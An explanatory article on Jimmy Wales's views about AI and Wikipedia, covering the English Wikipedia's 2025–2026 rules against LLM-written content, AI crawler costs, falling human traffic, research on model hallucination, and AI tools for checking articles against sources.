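# Jimmy Wales on AI, Wikipedia and the Wikimedia Foundation

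## Wales's role, Wikipedia's rules on AI, and what AI companies owe

Jimmy Wales is an American and British internet entrepreneur who launched Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia, with Larry Sanger and others in January 2001. Volunteers write it in more than 300 languages, and it is one of the ten most visited websites in the world. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, interviewers have repeatedly asked Wales whether AI could do the volunteers' job. He says AI makes too many mistakes to write an encyclopedia, though it could help people check one.

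The AI systems in question are large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They power ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Much of the text they learn from comes from Wikipedia, so people also ask Wales what the models' makers owe in return.

### Who decides what

Wales is a trustee of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Wikipedia's servers, builds its software and raises its money, but he does not run Wikipedia. He chaired the Foundation's board from 2003 to 2006 and is now chair emeritus. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026), announcing his appearance at a summit in New Delhi, described him as "Wikipedia founder and Foundation Board Member". Some accounts overstate his role. For example, 97th Floor's *How the Most Trusted Page on the Internet is Tackling AI* (2026), a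 marketing agency's write-up of its podcast with him, wrongly describes him as running the Foundation.

Wikipedia's editors, not the Foundation, write the articles and make the rules for their content. Anyone can become an editor, and an editor who wants a new rule proposes it on a public page, where others debate it and try to reach broad agreement. Each language edition has its own community and rules. In Thoma's interview *Jimmy Wales* (2026), which *Fortune* republished from its Greek edition, Wales put the number of regular editors at 60,000 to 80,000 worldwide, with about 5,000 doing most of the work. He is one of many editors, though he has more influence than most. In 2014 he compared himself to a constitutional monarch, with no real power. The editors do have some power. In June 2025, for example, the Foundation halted a trial of AI-written article summaries after they objected.

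Their most important content rules are older than ChatGPT. Verifiability means that readers must be able to check an article's claims against a reliable published source, so it is not enough for a claim to be true. Neutrality means that an article represents the significant published views fairly and in proportion, which can be difficult. Wales's example is the invention of the airplane, where English speakers think of the Wright brothers and people elsewhere may have learned a different story. Notability means that a subject gets an article only if enough reliable, independent sources exist about it. Wales told Thoma that he dislikes the word because it sounds like a verdict on a person's importance. He said his mother is very important to him, but that doesn't mean she should have an entry.

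### The rules on AI text

In 2023 editors of the English Wikipedia considered a ban on AI and judged it too harsh. They changed their minds in stages, starting in August 2025 with a rule about deletion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that removing an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, with a fast track for clear cases such as vandalism and advertising. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported that editors had extended the fast track to AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria. Administrators, who are editors with extra powers such as deletion, can now remove these articles without waiting a week.

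One sign is a leftover phrase in which the chatbot addresses its user, such as "Here is your article about", which whoever posted the text probably hadn't read through. Another is invented references. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who look for such text, says in *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* that the criterion covers pages that could plausibly have come only from a language model and that apparently no person had reasonably reviewed. In August, then, the rule did not apply to articles that a model had drafted and an editor had carefully checked.

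That changed on 24 November 2025, when editors adopted a guideline on new articles. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted its central sentence: language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". The guideline did not prohibit pasting AI-written paragraphs into existing articles. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

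The replacement was accepted within four months, on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, which describes editors overwhelmed by reports of AI-related problems. Adair found that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly backed it. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. The editor who proposed the new rule told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", on a scale no human editor could match even with a chatbot's help.

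Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content" in new or existing articles, with two exceptions.

The first is copyediting. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and may accept some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content. The version that Adair quoted on 23 March allowed "refinements", but by 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the guideline, the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits". The guideline also warns that a model can go further than the editor asked and change the meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports the text. For example, if a source reports that a drug may reduce pain and the model changes the sentence to say that it "reduces pain", the article fails verifiability even though the footnote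 is still there.

The second exception is translation from another language's Wikipedia. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, and must also remove anything the model made up and check the original article's sources.

The rule is a guideline that editors of the English edition "should generally follow", with room for exceptions. Writing like a chatbot is not enough evidence on its own to punish someone. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but didn't think it went far enough. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content describes a tougher procedure for editors with an established history of AI use, which lets the volunteers who clean up revert a series of their edits without reviewing each one. The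 ban was still in place in October 2026, when IBTimes UK interviewed a volunteer about it for *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

Wales had no special part in any of these decisions. When he told Thoma that "we don't allow AI to be used to write Wikipedia articles", he was reporting a rule that editors had made. Later in the interview he said, less strongly, that "we discourage" it. The timing may explain some of this imprecision. He described Wikipedia as almost 25 years old, an age it reached in January 2026, so the interview may have taken place before the March ban.

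### Free text, paid delivery

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy, change and share its text without paying, even for profit, as long as they give credit. When Thoma suggested that Wales wanted technology companies to pay for training their models on Wikipedia, he corrected her, saying the Foundation doesn't charge for the data and "under our licensing model, we couldn't".

Wales also doesn't object to companies training AI on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's mission is to provide free knowledge to everyone, and he considers better-informed AI part of that. He has said that an AI trained only on X, Elon Musk's social network, would be "a very stupid and angry AI". He made the same remark on 97th Floor's podcast, where he called X by its old name, Twitter. The remark is a joke about data quality, and he cites no experiment to support it.

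Wales is less happy with how AI companies give credit. He called attribution an ethical responsibility and said AI systems had so far done badly at it, according to *Grokepedia an unrealistic idea that won't work*, a February 2026 report from the New Delhi summit by the Indian news agency IANS. In May he told 97th Floor that the companies were getting better but still had room to improve.

Wales complains that AI companies' crawlers cost the Foundation money. These programs fetch web pages automatically and in bulk, using computing power and bandwidth that the Foundation pays for. 97th Floor cites a Pew Research estimate of more than 88 billion page views by bots and other non-human visitors in 2025. "Hammering us with millions of requests costs real money," Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026, in a story TechCentral.ie published as *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder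 says* (2026). The money comes from millions of donors who give about $10 each on average. He thinks they gave it to support an encyclopedia, and that it isn't reasonable for them to subsidise some of the richest companies in the world.

Wales therefore says that heavy users should "pay their fair share". The Foundation sells them a managed feed through Wikimedia Enterprise, which delivers articles in a structured form over a channel meant for bulk use. Companies pay for this delivery and get no extra rights to the text. A company that refuses to pay may still train on Wikipedia without owing anything for the content, but it isn't entitled to download millions of pages on demand from the Foundation's servers.

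This makes "fair share" a moral claim rather than a legal debt, and it leaves the Foundation in an awkward bargaining position, asking for money from companies that can lawfully have the text for free. Its practical leverage is control over access. "We're starting to block the ones who aren't behaving themselves," Wales told AFP, adding that "we'll see how that goes". 97th Floor paraphrases the policy differently, saying the Foundation has begun blocking crawlers from companies that won't pay for structured access. Wales's own words support the narrower version, in which crawlers are blocked for how they behave. Blocking a crawler because it overloads the servers is consistent with charging for a service. If the Foundation blocked a well-behaved crawler that put little load on the servers only because its owner hadn't paid, the charge would start to look like a price for the content.

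In June, Wales called the Foundation "very successful" at signing agreements with several technology giants, though AFP's story gives neither names nor sums, so it is hard to judge how much of the cost the agreements cover. Such deals are also poorly suited to traffic from personal AI agents. Wales told 97th Floor that an agent doing research might open dozens of Wikipedia pages in one session for a single user. One such user puts little load on the servers, and nobody is going to negotiate a contract with them, but a few hundred million would create heavy traffic.

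### The fall in visits

Human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen while bot traffic has grown. The usual figure for the decline, 8%, comes from the Foundation. In an explanation reproduced by FlowingData (2025), the Foundation's Marshall Miller said that staff noticed an unusual amount of apparently human traffic in May 2025, mostly from Brazil, which led them to update the system that tells bots from people. On the revised count, human page views over the next few months were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The figure does not directly measure how many people visited. Wales was still quoting it in the summer of 2026.

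He mainly blames Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that answer simple questions at the top of its search results. Miller blamed both generative AI and social media. A University of Washington paper found that AI Overviews cut the visits that search engines send to Wikipedia by about 5%, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes the measure. Even if the figure is right, 5% of search visits is less than 5% of all visits, so the summaries probably account for only part of the drop.

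Reports conflict on how bad Wales thinks the fall is. IANS reported that he called it "a disaster" in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. In May he told 97th Floor, "It's not a disaster for us", and in June AFP quoted him calling it "meaningful" but "not a disaster". He may have changed his mind in those three months, but my guess is that IANS more likely left out a "not". It quotes only two words without the sentence around them, and the later interviews agree almost word for word.

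Wales is calm partly because people who get a quick fact from Google, such as Tom Cruise's age, were never going to read much of Wikipedia, and others still spend a long time wandering from article to article. He contrasts this with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, whose traffic he says has fallen by around 90% because AI tools now answer the same questions well. He is also calm about money because Wikipedia, unlike Stack Overflow, is not a business. It sells no advertising, and many of its donations come through emails to past donors.

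That argument is reasonable for this year's budget but weaker for the future supply of donors and editors, who start out as readers. According to 97th Floor's account of the interview, most editors arrived from a search engine, read for a while and eventually noticed that they could change the page. Even someone who came to look up Tom Cruise's age might have fixed a typo. At the 2026 Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, Wales said that search engines that keep visitors on their own pages are changing how Wikipedia finds its editors. About 5,000 people do most of the work, so even a small shortfall in newcomers would matter.

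## Why Wales says language models cannot write an encyclopedia

Wales's main objection to AI-written articles is hallucination: false or invented output, such as a book that does not exist, that a model presents as fact. He gave the fullest version of the argument in the interview that Thoma published in August 2026, where he made three claims:

- Language models produce likely text, not checked statements.
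- Their errors become more common as the topic gets more obscure.
- The errors are believable, so people miss them.

The argument also assumes that much of an encyclopedia is about obscure subjects, which Wales did not say to Thoma. If Wikipedia covered only people as famous as Taylor Swift, a model that was accurate about Taylor Swift might be good enough. This premise is inferred, but Wales came close to stating it at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon in November 2023. Tom's Guide's *Wikipedia founder warns against relying on ChatGPT* quotes him saying that plenty of people already write about the Second World War and that "what we need is help on more obscure topics". The premise is also hard to dispute, since the English edition has more than seven million articles and few of their subjects are famous.

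### Why models invent things

A language model picks each next word because it is likely, without checking the sentence against a record of what is true. This rarely matters for a famous subject. Many pages in the training text give Taylor Swift's year of birth, so the most likely year is also the right one. If a provincial politician appears in that text only twice, dozens of years may be about equally likely, and the model may still write one of them.

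A language model could write that it doesn't know, but Wales told Thoma that it starts inventing because "it wants to provide a complete and confident answer", which is a loose way of putting it. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models handle concepts that do not exist, cites research that traces this to training, which encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain.

### Recipe links and book numbers

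Wales asked ChatGPT for recipes with links to famous chefs' websites, and every link led to a "not found" page, according to News Machines, a newsletter that covered his talk at the SXSW London festival in 2025. The addresses looked real because they had the chef's name followed by words such as "menu" and "recipe". A model can pick up that pattern from real addresses, but the pattern does not determine whether a page exists. Nobody could spot the fakes without clicking the links, which Wales says editors have to do.

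His other example comes from the German Wikipedia, where an editor wrote a program to check the ISBNs, or standard book numbers, of cited books. Rosenbaum reported in October 2025, in *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales isn’t worried about Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, that the program led the editor to a set of mistakes by one person. Wales told Thoma that they looked like typos at first, but the books turned out not to exist. The person was a newcomer who had asked ChatGPT for sources and put them in articles without realising that it could make them up. He apologised, and the other editors did not ban him.

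A made-up ISBN gets past a human reader because it is just a long number. A program can catch most of them because the last digit is a check on the others. In a 13-digit ISBN, if you multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add up the results, the total must be a multiple of ten. About one in ten randomly invented ISBNs would pass that test, and a library catalogue could catch those. Wales doesn't explain which test the German editor's program used, but if it used this one, that would explain why the errors first looked like typos.

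### Real sources, missing claims

Clicking a link or looking up a book only shows that the source exists. An editor still has to read the source to find out whether it supports the article, and AI-written text often contains claims that its sources don't support.

The best evidence comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit whose programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that staff ran 3,078 articles from those programmes through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%. Around half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles by hand.

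The main problem was failed verification, not made-up sources. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles cited a real, relevant-sounding source for a plausible sentence, but the source did not contain the information. Wiki Education found that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Some of those sentences may be true, but verifiability requires that readers be able to confirm them from the source. The staff also probably spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the writers had spent on them.

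The study doesn't give a comparable rate for articles that people wrote, so its two-thirds figure can't show how much worse AI text is. A reader asked for that rate when ColinWright (2026) posted the study to the programmers' forum Hacker News, saying that Wikipedia has always had claims its sources don't support. In a follow-up, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff say that text flagged by Pangram is very likely to fail verification. That suggests that unflagged text does better, but they give no numbers.

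The study's detector, Pangram, flags text that reads like a chatbot's, so it probably misses articles that someone drafted with AI and then thoroughly rewrote. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much it misses, so the results apply mainly to text that people pasted in with little checking. Fewer participants now do this. After the organisation began giving guidance and warnings in autumn 2025, the flagged share of their work fell to just above 10%, from a peak that spring. Staff allow flagged text on Wikipedia only if the participant can quote the passage that supports each claim.

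### Obscure topics and believable errors

Research on models that answer from memory supports Wales's point about obscure topics. *PhantomBench* calls it a well-established finding that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. Rare facts are hard to check in bulk, so the researchers tested models on invented concepts, which they knew had no true description. Models treated these much as they treated real but rare concepts.

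*LLMpedia* (2026), by Saeed and Razniewski, is closer to Wikipedia's situation. They had models write an encyclopedia entirely from memory, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about a million of the articles. About 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article, so they are a reasonable stand-in for obscure topics. Of the claims about those subjects that the researchers could check against the web, 57.6% were true. That is far too low for an encyclopedia, though a stronger model would probably do better.

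A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), covers about 1.3 million articles from three families of models and concludes that a model's "dominant failure is silence, not error". That doesn't fit well with Wales's description of models that fill every gap with invention. Omissions are also a smaller problem for Wikipedia than errors, since an editor can fill a gap later and a missing article misleads nobody.

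Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, finds that AI is pretty good at finding obscure details on the internet. Wales's claim about obscurity is therefore strongest for a model that must recall facts without searching for them.

His claim that the errors are believable also has some support. He told Thoma that anyone would dismiss an AI's claim that Taylor Swift was the first person on Mars, but a wrong name for one of her relatives could slip through. *FactNet* (2026) asked models questions based on 2,000 facts without giving them sources, then sorted the wrong answers. Near misses made up 86% of the errors: about 34% confused things with similar names, 28% swapped dates, such as a death for a birth, and 24% gave a wrong number with the right unit. The breakdown appears to be for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may err differently.

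Wales tests each new chatbot by asking who his wife is. She worked in British politics and is, in his words, "not famous but known". He told Rosenbaum's audience in 2025 that the answer is always "plausible but wrong", and he had said much the same of ChatGPT two years earlier. The result fits both of his claims, but it comes from one question about one person.

### The 79% figure

In February 2026 Wales told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that hallucination gets worse as a model goes deeper into a niche subject. Gizmodo's *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a ‘Cartoon Imitation’ of Wikipedia* supports his complaints about hallucination with a 2025 OpenAI study in which "even their advanced models" hallucinated at rates as high as 79%. The reporter added that figure, and the article does not attribute it to Wales. The abstract of Bloomberg's *Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From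 Musk's Grokipedia* (Sen and Strumpf, 2026) does not mention it.

OpenAI (2025) published the number on 16 April 2025 in a document about the safety of two new models, o3 and o4-mini. The number is o4-mini's score on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI had chosen to be hard for its earlier models. The document also gives results for an older model, o1, and for PersonQA, a test about people.

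| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucinated | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |

The 79% was the worst result in the table, and it came from the smaller of the two new models. OpenAI notes that small models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. A model's willingness to guess also affects its results. On SimpleQA, o1 and o3 got almost the same share right, but o1's shares of right and wrong answers add up to only 91%, which suggests that it declined to answer about one question in eleven, while o3 answered practically all of them. The 79% is a real result, but it is weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would write an article.

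A more recent test more closely resembles the German ISBN case. Programmers often build on packages, ready-made code that they download by name, and a package name, like an ISBN, can look right without belonging to anything. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, each of which wrote code about 40,000 times. The models invented between 3.6% (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names they used. The best model in a 2024 study also invented 3.6%, so the best result had not improved in two years, although the newer test did not include the companies' strongest models.

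Even a rate this low would be a problem for Wikipedia. If each reference independently had a 4% chance of being invented, an article with 30 references would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one fake.

### What if the model has sources?

These problems seem easy to fix by giving the model reliable sources and making it cite one for every claim. The model would then work from documents instead of memory, much as a human editor does. A subject's obscurity would also matter less, because the notability rule already limits Wikipedia to subjects with enough reliable sources. Wales suggested part of this in 2023, when he told Axios that AI providers should supply citations with their facts to get beyond "plausible-sounding nonsense".

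Sources help, but Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that many errors remain. They used 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding to start conversations with models, which had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge fetched the sources, including full PDFs, and checked whether they supported the claims. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

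A model given a source is still predicting text. The source makes a supported sentence much more likely, but the model can still merge two findings or add a detail that usually appears in articles of that kind. The result is a claim cited to a real source that doesn't contain it. Wiki Education found this error, and PolitiFact found it in Grokipedia too.

The 30% figure is not an error rate for encyclopedia articles. The researchers designed the test to be hard, and mistakes early in a conversation led to more mistakes later, an effect that matters less for an article written in one go. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.5. A developer could add a second model to check the citations and delete any that fail.

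Still, Wales's argument that nothing ties a model's sentences to a source applies only to a model that writes from memory. If the model has good sources, he has to rely on measured error rates, which can fall. He seems to accept that they might. Asked in October 2025 whether AI might draft articles, he answered "I wouldn't say absolutely never", according to BBC Science Focus' *How AI could soon be used by Wikipedia, according to its founder*. He told Thoma that the error rate is "still too high" for final authorship.

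### How his view has changed

Wales was more hopeful in early 2023. He told London's *Evening Standard* that a ChatGPT entry on the Empire State Building was still some way off, but "certainly closer than I would have thought two years ago". New Atlas' *Jimmy Wales is considering using GPT to write Wikipedia* quotes his estimate that tripling the number of entries with AI would add no more than £1,000 a year to running costs.

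Wales was already worried, though, that language models make things up. The Decoder's *Wikipedia isn't yet ready to rely on AI for its text* gives his example, in which ChatGPT said that no plane had ever crashed into the Empire State Building, then corrected itself and named a B-25 bomber. The Decoder calls the second answer wrong too, but a B-25 did hit the building in July 1945. The first answer shows that models of that period also got famous subjects wrong.

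By November 2023 he had lost enthusiasm for the idea. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Founder Says ChatGPT-4 Is Terrible At Writing Wikipedia Articles* reports an interview in which he called GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, "terrible" at writing a Wikipedia article. He said it missed a lot, made plausible mistakes and invented sources, and he called the result "a mess". In the same interview he predicted that superhuman AI would take at least fifty years. At Web Summit that month he said AI that matches human thinking was 20 or 30 years away.

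In his later remarks, Wales talks about current models and makes no such predictions. In October 2025 he told BBC Science Focus that the latest models were "nowhere near good enough" by Wikipedia's standards. In June 2026 he told AFP that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad".

The 2023 forecasts have held up poorly, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with his guidance, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

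That doesn't refute his argument about encyclopedias, because mathematicians did not have to trust Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An invented step would have failed the check. Wikipedia has no such check for a sentence about a provincial politician, so someone has to find the source and read it.

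## Using AI to find errors and help editors

Wales doesn't trust language models to write articles, but he wants to use them to check articles that people have written. A mistake does much less harm when a model is checking an article than when it is writing one.

An editor has to compare every sentence of an AI-written article with its source. Skimming isn't enough. Most of the AI-written edits that Wiki Education's staff reverted "seemed acceptable with a cursory review", according to a passage quoted on the website Ftrain. When a model instead flags one sentence in an existing article, the editor can check that sentence's source and accept or reject the suggestion. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes but leaves the article unchanged.

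Checking is also easier for the model because it can work from the article and the source instead of recalling obscure facts from training.

### Wales's own trial

At SXSW London in June 2025, Wales described a small tool he had built to check articles against their sources. According to News Machines, it extracts an article's sources and asks a model what information in them the article leaves out. It then asks, "is there anything in the article that's not supported by the sources?"

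In October he told BBC Science Focus that he had been trying this on short entries and that "it's pretty good at that". He was less enthusiastic at a CNBC event the same month, where Rosenbaum reports that he called AI "kind of okay" at finding extra information in existing sources. Wales does not name the model, say how many articles he tried or give an error rate in any of these accounts, so his assessment is one experienced editor's impression that nobody else can check.

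Wales told the SXSW audience that the tool would miss things and sometimes be wrong, and that nobody should let it edit Wikipedia because "it makes stuff up left and right". He told the CNBC audience that the work could be more useful if Wikipedia trained its own model, but that the cost had deterred it from any formal effort.

### An invented example

Suppose a short article about a bridge cites a 1931 newspaper story and a 1988 council report. An editor gives a model all three texts and asks which of the article's statements the sources don't support. The bridge, the sources and the model's answers are all made up.

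| Article | Source | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1913. | Newspaper: it opened in May 1931. | Not supported | Correct flag |
| It is 60 metres long. | Council: it is 197 feet long. | Not supported | False alarm, since 197 feet is 60 metres |
| Edith Marsh designed it. | Newspaper: Marsh's firm built it to the county engineer's design. | Supported | Missed error |

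The editor corrects the date and rejects the second flag after converting the units. The third sentence is the worrying one because nothing prompts the editor to check it. The article is no worse than before, unless the editor assumes that unflagged sentences are correct and stops reading the sources.

The model might also flag an eleven-month closure that is in the council report but not in the article. The editor would still have to decide whether the closure was important enough to include. If the newspaper had printed the wrong opening date and the article had copied it, the check would miss the error because the two dates would match.

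### Checking citations

Researchers had tested a similar idea before Wales described his tool. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes SIDE, a neural network from a study published in October 2023. The researchers trained it on the references in featured articles, the 8,000 or so articles that Wikipedia's editors rate as their best. SIDE flags citations that probably don't support their claims, then searches the web for better ones.

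SIDE seems to have been better at flagging weak citations than at replacing them. Among the 10% of citations that it rated most likely to fail, people preferred its replacements to the originals. But according to the University of Edinburgh page, Wikipedia users who tested SIDE were twice as likely to prefer neither reference as to prefer the one it suggested. If neither reference will do, the flag is useful, but the editor still has to find a source.

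*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) summarises an October interview with Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup. Lebleu said that another volunteer had made an AI tool that flags citations that don't match their claims, but that the tool still makes mistakes.

The same report gives an example of what such a tool needs to catch. An article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, contained AI-written passages that cited German and French sources. Both sources were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

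### Contradictions between articles

In an *Evening Standard* interview, *Why Jimmy Wales won't yet trust AI to write Wikipedia* (Hunt, 2023), Wales suggested giving a model two Wikipedia entries and asking whether any of their statements contradict each other, a check that doesn't need outside sources. Slashdot's *Will Wikipedia Be Written by AI?* (2023) quotes the proposal. A person could do this by reading the articles side by side, but Wales thought automating it could produce hundreds of examples for editors to look at.

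The hard part is choosing which articles to compare. Seven million articles make about 24.5 trillion pairs, so a program can't compare them all.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, describes a system called CLAIRE that helps people find contradictions in Wikipedia. It takes one fact, searches Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it, and uses the results to choose what to search for next. It then scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and shows the evidence to a person. The researchers had noticed that people are generally good at judging whether two passages conflict but struggle to find the relevant pages, so CLAIRE automates the search.

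In one of their examples, a Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year the French title Duke of Châtellerault was created, but that was the year the first duke was born. He received the title in 1515.

The researchers tested CLAIRE with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, who had a median of 2,124 edits. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, which highlighted suspicious claims in the browser, and 30 minutes on a different article without it, in random order. They couldn't do outside searches in the CLAIRE session, but in the other they could use any tool, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

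This study is the best evidence for Wales's general idea because it compares what editors achieve with and without a tool. However, it included only eight people. The researchers also chose the articles from a pool of ten that they knew contained several inconsistencies, so an editor working through ordinary articles would probably gain less.

Semnani and colleagues estimated how common contradictions are by running CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these as real inconsistencies, or 3.3% of the sample. CLAIRE may have missed others, so they call this a lower bound. However, the sample is small and their 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so the true rate could be below 3.3%.

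The figure also doesn't mean that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts are wrong. When two statements conflict, one may be right, and the contradiction doesn't show which.

CLAIRE can help an editor but is unsuitable as a replacement for one. With its help, a person could find 23 problems by examining the 44 facts it flagged instead of all 700. About half of the flags were right, which is excellent for a list of things to check. But a program that automatically changed all 44 facts would have altered 21 in which nobody had confirmed a problem. For the other 23, it would still have had to go back to the original sources to work out which of the conflicting statements was wrong.

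The researchers also built a harder test of 955 facts, deliberately including many that looked suspicious, and measured how well systems could separate the inconsistent ones from the rest without human help. CLAIRE did best, with an AUROC of 75.1%. This means it had about a 75% chance of rating a randomly chosen inconsistent fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would score 50%. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would have to measure that before letting one edit alone.

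### The rejected draft

Wales's most controversial suggestion concerned advice to newcomers. New editors can submit a draft article for review, and volunteers who reject one often use a helper script, AFCH, that posts a standard message. In July 2025 Wales wrote on his Wikipedia talk page about a draft that had failed this review years earlier. Someone later tried to improve the draft and resubmitted it, but received exactly the same message.

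brucethemoose, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, reproduced much of Wales's post. Wales compared the message to "Computer says no", a comedy catchphrase about unhelpful officials, although in this case a person had made the decision. He wanted to help but couldn't tell what the rejection referred to, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and asked for advice. He thought the answer was "pretty good" and wondered whether AFCH could offer something similar. He said he would prefer that people write a careful reply to every newcomer, but that reviewers with a pile of drafts don't have time.

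His complaint about the message is fair. If the founder of Wikipedia can't work out what a rejection means, a newcomer has little chance.

But the advice was bad. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reported that editors found it full of mistakes, and its headline quotes their description of the idea as the "antithesis of Wikipedia". In the passages that brucethemoose quotes, they made three specific objections:

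- ChatGPT suggested citing a source that wasn't in the draft.
- It recommended relying on press releases from Harvard Business School for other citations.
- It mixed up notability, verifiability and the rule on giving different views their proper weight.

The first point isn't always a fault, since a weak draft may well need new sources, but a newcomer would have to check that the source existed and said what ChatGPT implied. The second is more serious because Wikipedia doesn't treat press releases as independent, so they can't help establish notability. A newcomer who followed the advice could do more work, resubmit the draft and get the same rejection a third time, which was the problem Wales had set out to solve.

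One editor also worried that newcomers might take the advice as an accurate account of the rules and, if it was wrong "even 5% of the time", repeat the mistakes on other pages.

Another Lemmy user defended Wales, asking how a list of possible reasons could be worse than a generic message. It could be worse if the reasons are wrong, because the generic message is vague but doesn't mislead anyone. Bad output is also harder for users to catch here than with his source-checking tool. An experienced editor can open the source and reject a bad flag, but a newcomer asking about Wikipedia's rules doesn't know them well enough to recognize bad advice.

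The idea might still work if the reviewer read the note before sending it. The reviewer knows the rules and has just looked at the draft, so they should notice an obvious mistake about press releases. But checking each note would take up some of the time Wales was trying to save, and a tired reviewer might start approving the notes unread.

The published accounts of Wales's interviews that October don't mention the dispute. He talks in them about using AI to check articles, which is much easier to defend.

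### Bias and niche news

Wales has proposed two ways to look for bias. One, which he described at SXSW, is to have his source-checking tool also check whether an article is biased compared with its sources. This could reveal that an editor had left out a source's criticism of a politician, but not that an editor had cited only friendly sources, because the article would reflect those sources accurately.

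The other is an AI that runs constantly over all of Wikipedia and points out patterns. In BBC Science Focus' *Elon Musk?*, an interview about threats to Wikipedia, he gave the example of articles on Nobel Prize-winning economists, which he said tend to mention the families of the women but not those of the men. No single article would look wrong, so an editor reading one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

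A person can check a claim like that by counting, so this is a sensible job for an assistant. A report that an article "seems biased" would be harder to check. The model may also have the same bias it is meant to detect, since models are trained on Wikipedia and Wales worries that they pick up its slant. He gives no results for either kind of scan.

His newest proposal, from June 2026, is for AI agents to tell editors about niche news they would otherwise miss. He told AFP that "we would not let it edit directly". If an agent raised a false alarm, an editor would only have to take a quick look at a news story.

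An alert service could help editors make better use of local news coverage, but it can find only what someone has published. Wales told Thoma that in many places it is easier to write about a city in 1975, when it had a local newspaper, than about the same city today. He called the decline of local journalism a real problem that Wikipedia doesn't yet know how to solve.

### The Foundation's tools

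In June 2025, a month before Wales's post about the draft, the Wikimedia Foundation began testing Simple Article Summaries, a feature that offered readers AI-written summaries of articles. Editors objected at once. One called it a "ghastly idea", and others feared that invented details would damage readers' trust in the site. The Foundation halted the rollout that month but said it was still interested in generative AI. The summaries had the same weakness as the draft advice, because both gave AI text to people who were poorly equipped to spot its mistakes.

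The Foundation's official strategy, published two months earlier, is closer to what Wales recommends. News Machines lists four uses for AI: automating moderators' repetitive tasks, making information easier to find, helping to translate common topics, and guiding new volunteers. The Foundation prioritized checking content over generating it, reasoning that editors can handle only so much new material. More AI-written drafts would add to their queue. The plan runs for three years, with annual reviews. A dedicated machine-learning team builds the tools.

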